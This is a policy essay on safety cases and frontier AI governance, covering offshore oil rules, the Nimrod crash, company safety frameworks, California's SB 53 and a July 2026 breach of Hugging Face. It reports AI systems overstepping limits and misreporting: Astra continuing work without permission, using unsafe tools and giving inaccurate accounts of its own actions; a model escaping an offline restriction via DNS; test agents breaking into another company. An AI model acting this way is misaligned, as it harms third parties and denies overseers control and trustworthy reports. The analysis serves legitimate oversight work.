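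HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the regulations' cost to the industry by the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion and judged their effect on safety management to be positive. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine of the companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and most of the others credited Cullen's report instead. Many managers found the risk calculations useful, for example in identifying risks they had not known about. This is modest evidence, drawn from interviews, that a duty to search for hazards can uncover unlisted ones. HSE also reported a substantial reduction in risk, but this finding deserves less weight because it relied on figures from a limited number of the operators' own safety cases. Managers complained about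 paperwork, and some doubted that the calculations deserved as much trust as HSE gave them.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 RAF Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe in an enclosed bay. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger. The safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, was the best chance to find this danger.

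BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. In his executive summary, reposted by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately kept the scale of this from the ministry. One of these hazards was H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot pipe. The ministry's team later rated H73 "tolerable". BAE responded that the cause of the accident would never be finally determined, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

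The Military Aviation Authority lists errors in the Nimrod safety case that anyone who worked on the aircraft could have corrected. The safety case relied on fire detection and suppression in the bay, but the bay had neither. It described the hot pipe as in use only while the engines started, but crews used it throughout the flight. It put the rate of leaks from fuel couplings at one per million flying hours, although the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988. If that rate was per aircraft rather than per coupling, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. Few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that the safety case existed.

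The safety case had therefore identified only part of the fatal hazard. Its records listed the fire risk around the pipe as a numbered item that no one had yet resolved. The case never identified the danger from a valve just ahead of the bay, the most likely source of the fuel, even though fuel had already escaped there during refuelling and seeped back into the fuselage. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which meant the people writing the case were documenting a conclusion they already held.

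In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted them to be short, and he wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to play a major part in writing them. He also wanted writers to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", because a writer who sets out to prove safety tends to stop looking for danger.

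### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases came to frontier AI in 2024, mainly through papers by Buhl and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues. Buhl's team distinguished a safety case from a developer's safety framework, which applies to all of the developer's models. A safety case concerns one model and must explain why following the framework makes that model safe enough. If the framework relies on capability thresholds, for instance, the developer must justify where it set them. A safety case therefore gives an outsider the material to review whether the framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer complied with it.

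Buhl's team accepted that specific rules have advantages, such as being easier for the public to scrutinise. They thought safety cases could still suit frontier AI because nobody can yet say which precise measures would be enough, and because developers know more than any regulator.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Britain's AI Security Institute set out a research agenda on them in 2024. Its researchers have since published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks, and a sketch of a safety case for AI control, meaning safeguards intended to hold even if a model tries to subvert them. The companies adopted safety cases voluntarily and the institute's work is research, so none of this gives anyone a power like HSE's to keep a platform shut.

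*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York, argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In most AI safety cases, the developer argues at release that tests of the finished model found nothing too dangerous. Aircraft engineers can point to decisions throughout a plane's design that made a crash less likely, rather than just to the fact that it did not crash in testing. A similar safety case for AI would start before training, with choices such as what to leave out of the training data, and continue until the developer retired the system.

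This criticism is right about timing, because a safety case written only for release would miss harm during testing, such as the July 2026 breach. Buhl et al. allowed for safety cases about training decisions but used release as their main example. The comparison with aircraft is harder to apply to AI, because developers learn most of what a model can do by testing the finished product.

The York researchers also answer Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Safety cases should work that way, but the Nimrod case gives Greenblatt's worry some support.

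### Hazards that the author did not identify

Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, warned against the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" because it often hides a messier situation. The claim can also be true while a hazard that nobody identified destroys the system. But whoever writes a safety case can prepare for unidentified hazards in several ways.

A safety case can be open about the doubt that remains. Safety engineers call the risk left after an operator has taken precautions "residual risk", and for a known hazard it may be measurable. The York researchers cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, on a training method to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. The method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. OpenAI and Apollo could measure what remained because they knew what to test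 for. For unidentified hazards, a safety case can only describe the search, including who looked, how they looked and how recently they found something new.

Limits on use also help, because a model that has no internet access and is available only to vetted staff has fewer ways to do harm, including ways nobody has thought of. If the developer later connects it to new tools, the original safety argument no longer applies. The Military Aviation Authority similarly says that a clearly defined context makes it easier to judge whether an argument still holds when an aircraft is used for a new task.

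A safety case can also list in advance the signs that would void its argument. For the imaginary model, one sign might be a user getting it to complete a task that, according to the tests, it could not do. Another might be a prompting method that raises its test scores past a stated level. The Nimrod safety case had effectively provided such a sign with its figure of one leak in a million hours, but nobody acted when the maintenance records contradicted it. A list of signs is useful only if someone is assigned to watch for them and the case states what happens next, such as withdrawing the model until the developer has a new argument.

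None of this identifies the hazard. Warning signs help when smaller failures precede a disaster, as they did with the Nimrod, but not when the first sign is the catastrophe itself. The probability in the top claim is also unreliable, because it covers only the routes to disaster that the author considered. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one chance in 1,000 that the search missed a route, and that such a route would lead to disaster with a probability of one in 100 each year. The yearly risk from missed routes would then be one in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit in the sketch. An operator who claims a risk of one in ten million is therefore implicitly claiming that the search for hazards was almost perfect.

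### Who can reject the argument

The company that writes a safety case knows more about the system than anyone else and has the most to gain from its acceptance. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to reach the conclusion the customer or designer wanted. An AI developer has the same incentive when a rival is about to release a model, and it can leave out an unfavorable test result without any outsider finding out.

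Defenders of the method reply that the law can require an independent challenge. HSE assesses every offshore case, and the Ministry of Defence, which both creates the risks of military flying and regulates them, keeps its regulator organisationally separate. The people who know the system best should write the case, and someone else should decide whether to accept it. Taking the writing away from the operator would not solve the problem, since the Nimrod case was wrong partly because the people who flew and repaired the aircraft had no part in it.

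But appointing an independent challenger does not ensure that anyone challenges the safety case. The ministry's independent adviser on the Nimrod case, the defence technology company QinetiQ, signed off BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports. A former inspector told Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails, and that the question of whether a safety case was adequate was "seldom asked". A law that requires independent challenge therefore has to specify a review of whether the safety case is adequate.

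For AI, the challenger would need to see failed and abandoned tests as well as those in the case, run its own tests, and have the power to refuse. It would also need expertise, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that AI expertise is concentrated inside the companies, although several governments have set up institutes to build their own. Independent auditors could supply some of it. With no accepted standards to settle the matter, a developer could dispute a refusal for months. The reversed burden of proof is most useful in such a dispute, because the model stays unreleased until the developer wins. This works only if the law forbids release without acceptance, as British law forbids operating an oil platform without an accepted safety case.

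## Company safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves, under their own safety frameworks, whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. Each framework is in effect a design basis that the company wrote for itself. The company chooses which hazards to consider, sets the level of ability that counts as dangerous, tests its own models and judges the results, and it can also rewrite the framework.

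### The frameworks and their versions

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It assigned models to AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. After the Seoul summit that year, publishing a framework became something like an industry norm. Twelve companies had done so by the time the research group SaferAI scored them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework but not published one.

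*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, shows that the frameworks have a good deal in common. Companies say they intend to elicit a model's full capabilities in tests, set times for testing, and halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. They also say they will update their policies.

Companies have revised their safety frameworks several times. OpenAI issued a second version in April 2025 and added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for its legal duties, in May 2026. Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to version 3.0 in 2025, and Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in February 2026.

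### One threshold, from test to decision

In August 2026 OpenAI applied its cybersecurity threshold to Astra, a model then in development, and enough of the process became public to follow it step by step.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either instantaneous or irreversible. Three areas qualified in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

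Staff then tested the model's coding and hacking, asked experts for their assessments, and compared the results with two trigger levels, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

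On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. It tightened its controls without having established that the model was that capable, as it had done for biology in 2025. This is a sensible way to handle an inconclusive test, because the burden of the uncertainty falls on the company.

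The controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, more monitoring, and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet them. The 2025 framework goes further, calling for a halt to development at Critical until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI decides when it has specified them, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether it complied.

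In the last step, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decides, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can act without the group. A committee of the board can reverse the decision. On 3 September the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It still released the model, which the framework allows if leadership judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had said it would ask government agencies and independent groups to evaluate Astra's hacking ability before release, but its framework did not require approval from any of them.

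### How the frameworks treat unlisted risks

SaferAI's researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions. A framework that doesn't mention a practice scores 0% for it, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the AI industry on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the scores are low not only because the standard is hard to meet.

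One group of criteria concerns risks that nobody has yet identified. The researchers looked for open-ended red-teaming by both company staff and outsiders, in which testers probe a model for dangers without a fixed list. A separate group of criteria covers the search for new risks after release.

| Company | Overall | Search for unknown risks before release | Search for new risks after release | Stated frequency of tests |
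|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 25% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

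Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on the search before release. The other three earned a few points for hints of one, such as NVIDIA's statement that it may test for "emerging risks". The search makes up 20% of a dimension worth 25% of the overall score, so it contributes at most 5 points out of 100. Anthropic would have risen from 34% to 39% with a perfect search. The third column is therefore more useful than the overall ranking to anyone who thinks unforeseen hazards are the main danger.

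The scores cover only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. Anthropic's researchers published work on open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the policy that SaferAI scored did not include it. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework promised. The scores also do not measure whether the promised practices were any good, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Still, a regulator who wants to hold a company to its framework has only the document to go on, and most of the documents contain nothing on this point.

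The three leading developers leave somewhat different gaps. Once someone has named a new risk, OpenAI can judge it against five criteria or place it among its Research Categories, which it studies without setting the same thresholds. But the criteria require a risk to be measurable, and a test is unlikely to exist when a new hazard first appears. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four risk domains that SaferAI suggested: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. A longer list makes omissions less likely, but the company described no search for risks outside it. Anthropic's score comes from version 2.2 of its policy and does not reflect version 3.

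Meta had the strongest plans for the period after release. It planned periodic exercises and workshops to find new threats and said it might add new risk domains. But it would design new tests only once a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so those tests would give a late warning.

A company can commit to looking for new categories of risk, as OpenAI did in its first framework in 2023. That version provided for a dedicated workstream to find and add them, and acknowledged that the existing list was almost certainly incomplete. The researchers found no equivalent in the 2025 version.

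### How a threshold can miss

Testers can tell that a model has crossed a capability threshold only if they manage to elicit the relevant ability. SaferAI scored OpenAI at 90% on elicitation, Anthropic and Microsoft at 75%, and five companies at 0%. Seven of the twelve companies said little or nothing about how later fine-tuning or added tools could make a model more capable. Companies also define the trigger for safeguards differently. Ayobami (2025) points out in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that Meta required safeguards only if a model had every ability needed for a threat scenario, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs. The same model could therefore count as dangerous under one company's framework and acceptable under another's.

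Other hazards fall in a domain that nobody tests, or between two domains. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies have clear triggers within each category of hazard but no explicit trigger or response for events that cross categories. Examples include a cyberattack that disables a research laboratory's biosafety systems, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous the situation is. A company could run good tests for hacking, biology and self-improvement and still have no plan for either case.

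A company can also stop testing for a hazard it once listed. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that this made tests of whether a model could spread disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. The 2026 companion document, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, includes harmful manipulation as one of its four risk areas, so it covers a type of risk that OpenAI's own framework had dropped.

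The remaining weakness is that a company may use a model internally before anyone has assessed the risks of that use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Finding the hazard through internal use was better than finding it after release, but the system was already in use when staff found it.

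OpenAI's framework did cover internal use to some extent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, credited the 2025 version with taking seriously the risk that a model pursues its own aims inside the company. But the critique objected that the safeguards sections did not state how much assurance a safeguard must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

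OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap, because it in effect relied on an incomplete list of dangerous activities. The company had concentrated on internal deployments and its largest runs of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) because it considered these the riskiest. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every training run and every other use in which models had tools.

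### How much margin a test needs

Suppose a company tests its models and finds them below a threshold. The result has to hold until the next test, during which time new models, better prompting and added tools will raise the level of ability. If ability doubles every *d* months and the result must hold for *t* months, ability will grow by this factor:

margin = 2^(t/d)

Suppose, for illustration, that a company sets a threshold at hacking tasks that would take a human expert 16 hours, and that the length of task its models can complete doubles every three months. With yearly reviews, the company must allow for four doublings, a 16-fold margin, so it can rely on a review's result only if its models fail at tasks longer than one hour. With quarterly reviews, it must allow for one doubling, a twofold margin, so its models may handle tasks of up to eight hours.

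| Time the result must hold | Ability doubles every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 months | 4 | 16 | 64 |

Frequent testing also reduces the extra margin a company needs if its forecast is wrong. If it expects a doubling every three months but one occurs every two, a quarterly tester needs a margin of 2.8 instead of 2, while a yearly tester needs 64 instead of 16. Weak elicitation also raises the required margin. If testers bring out only half of a model's true ability, the quarterly margin rises from 2 to 4 and the yearly one from 16 to 32. At this pace, the year-long buffer in Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical safety case would have to be very large.

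Few companies give an outsider enough information to do this calculation. SaferAI gave six of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, no credit for stating how often they would test. Microsoft promised to repeat its tests at least every six months, which would require a fourfold margin if ability doubled every three months.

The calculation also needs a threshold on a measurable scale. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set one of its levels for automated AI research at progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, with twice the rate as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration over historical rates, so nobody can say whether a model is a factor of 4 below that threshold. A margin cannot help with a hazard that has no test, because there is nothing to apply the factor to.

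### What voluntary thresholds have achieved

The best evidence in favour of voluntary safeguards is that OpenAI has accepted delay and expense because of them. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computation it monitors.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users about the work it had done. During tests it sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and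 gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. Jain described a trade-off with what the company calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so a company that cared only about sales might well have released it.

We can learn less from the decision about capability thresholds, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after it reached the highest level on the company's cybersecurity scale. It stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its instructions, which is not a tracked category in the 2025 framework. OpenAI was therefore able to act on a problem that its thresholds did not describe, as a company facing an unlisted hazard should. But it set and applied the standard for that decision itself, and could have lowered it without breaking any rule in the framework.

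OpenAI's changes after the July breach were mostly toward more caution. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it now trained frontier models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It also had teams of its strongest models trying to break out of the training environment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

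An incident on 20 September shows why outsiders would want to check such promises. A research model that was supposed to be offline during training used a weakness in DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, to get around the restriction and reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, staff missed that deadline by about two hours, and the framework gave no outsider the right to ask why.

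### How freely companies rewrite them

SaferAI's study compared successive versions and found that several commitments had become weaker.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February and August 2025 | Would have outside teams test its safeguards and would notify law enforcement immediately | "May" give outside teams unredacted documents and "may" notify law enforcement |
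| Google DeepMind, 2.0 and 3.0 | Would update safety cases after red-teaming and revisions to its threat models | May update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 and 3.0 | Named the internal councils responsible for decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic, 2.2 and 3 | Would pause on its own if it lacked the required safeguards | No unilateral commitment to pause |

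A company has good reason to revise its framework as it learns. The researchers accept that some of the changes may reflect this, and that a company's internal practice may have become stricter while its public text became vaguer. They object that xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly justify their changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies were correcting their frameworks or weakening them. Anthropic did explain its change at length, which makes the decision easier to criticise, but it still removed its promise to pause.

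Companies have also reserved the right to take their competitors' models into account. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 allows it to consider how much risk its model adds to that of competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that if a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere, one company's restraint prevents little harm and loses it customers. But each company would be judging its rivals' safeguards from outside, and if one lowers its standard, the others have a reason to follow. Common limits would remove that reason, but the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 9 November 2026, does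 not set any. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and has no deadlines.

OpenAI is rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross thresholds it first set in 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (August 2026). This is an awkward time to revise the thresholds. If OpenAI had raised the Critical level in July, Astra might have stayed below it, and nothing in a voluntary framework would have prevented the change. OpenAI instead applied the existing level and has said that it will build on the existing framework. It is also unclear who does the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, but the company says that the team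 remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's promises about outside scrutiny shrank within two months. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

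The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the groups were well chosen but that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports but may not request changes merely because a finding is unfavourable. That is an improvement on 2025, when none of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An evaluator who learns of a new hazard in conversation could therefore be unable to describe it.

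### Taking the list out of the company's hands

Ayobami proposes that a regulator write the risk categories and thresholds and require specific actions at each level. The precedent is American banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed their own scenarios for testing their resilience. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve supplied common scenarios, and the banks used their own models to estimate the effects. A regulator could similarly tell every developer what to test for and leave the methods to the companies, which know their systems better.

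A common list that only named more hazards would have the same weakness as a company's own list. Ayobami therefore adds a catch-all. Each level of risk would come with sample tasks, and a model that could do an unlisted task of equal complexity or consequence would also belong in that level. This rule would catch some unanticipated capabilities, but the developer and regulator would have to agree on what counts as equal, and the developer would have an interest in arguing that nothing does.

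Mengesha wants companies to prepare for failure as well as to prevent it. A public authority would keep a register of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond that they would lose if they didn't follow their plans. An inspector could compare a filed plan with a company's conduct during a drill or a real incident, which is hard to do with a promise to take "appropriate" measures. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, so the register would omit whatever the panel had not imagined. But a plan for cutting off a model that has copied itself to outside servers could be useful even if nobody had foreseen how the model got there.

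## California's SB 53 and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law to require frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It also requires developers to report the worst accidents to the state. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

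### Who must do what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

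| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played | By release |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
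| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Tell the police or another suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs California's disaster response, receives the reports and summaries. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for them.

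A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, incident response and catastrophic risk from internal use. The last of these includes the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms, so the legislature had anticipated the kind of hazard that appeared in July. But the act requires only a description of the developer's approach and sets no minimum for how good that approach must be. SB 53 therefore gives the state grounds for a compliance review but not for an adequacy review.

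Even compliance can be hard to establish. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the new law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that reached the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level. Because OpenAI wrote the framework, it is well placed to argue about what the wording meant.

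Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid a critical safety incident would break the law but owe nothing under that section.

The act gives no official a right to enter a company's offices or demand its test records. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, so some evidence would be available for a lawsuit. Otherwise the state depends on employees to report problems. Staff whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the Attorney General about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and the company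 may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

Most of these duties depend on two definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. The work may be developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. In that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

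- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm that a model caused together with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

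A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- **Weights:** someone or something gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

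The word "foreseeable" limits what the act can do about hazards that no one anticipated. Courts usually judge foreseeability by what a reasonable person in the same position would have expected, so a developer that failed to look for an obvious danger could not excuse itself by saying the danger was unexpected. But a hazard that nobody could reasonably have expected is not a catastrophic risk under the act, and a framework need not address it. Read literally, the reporting duty has the same gap. An unforeseeable failure that did $2 billion of damage and injured nobody would fit none of the four categories of reportable incident.

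The act's whistleblower provisions contain a second, slightly wider definition. Its weights category also covers damage to property, and it extends to foundation models below the compute threshold. However, this definition determines which employees the provisions protect, not what a company must report.

### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group whose principles SB 53 endorses, then proposed a "trust but verify" approach.

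*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sets out the reasoning. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and the accumulated evidence helps lawmakers write better rules later.

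This is a reasonable response to ignorance, and it resembles the management-based rules used in other dangerous industries. It works only if someone verifies compliance, and the legislature removed much of the verification from the bill. According to a July 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 at that point required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September, according to another Assembly analysis, amendments had dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns. The amendments had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation.

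OpenAI was among the companies that had urged restraint in regulation. In an August 2025 letter to the state, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine the Space Race if California had burdened its aerospace industry with rules that slowed innovation.

The remaining verification depends mostly on a company or its staff coming forward. For example, a developer must send a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that has not assessed a particular use has nothing to send about it.

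### The events of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The tests used reduced safeguards and an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity in the incident that followed. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

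| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using the internet when it should not be able to |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity causes an internal service to fail; it makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
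| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account; METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish theirs |

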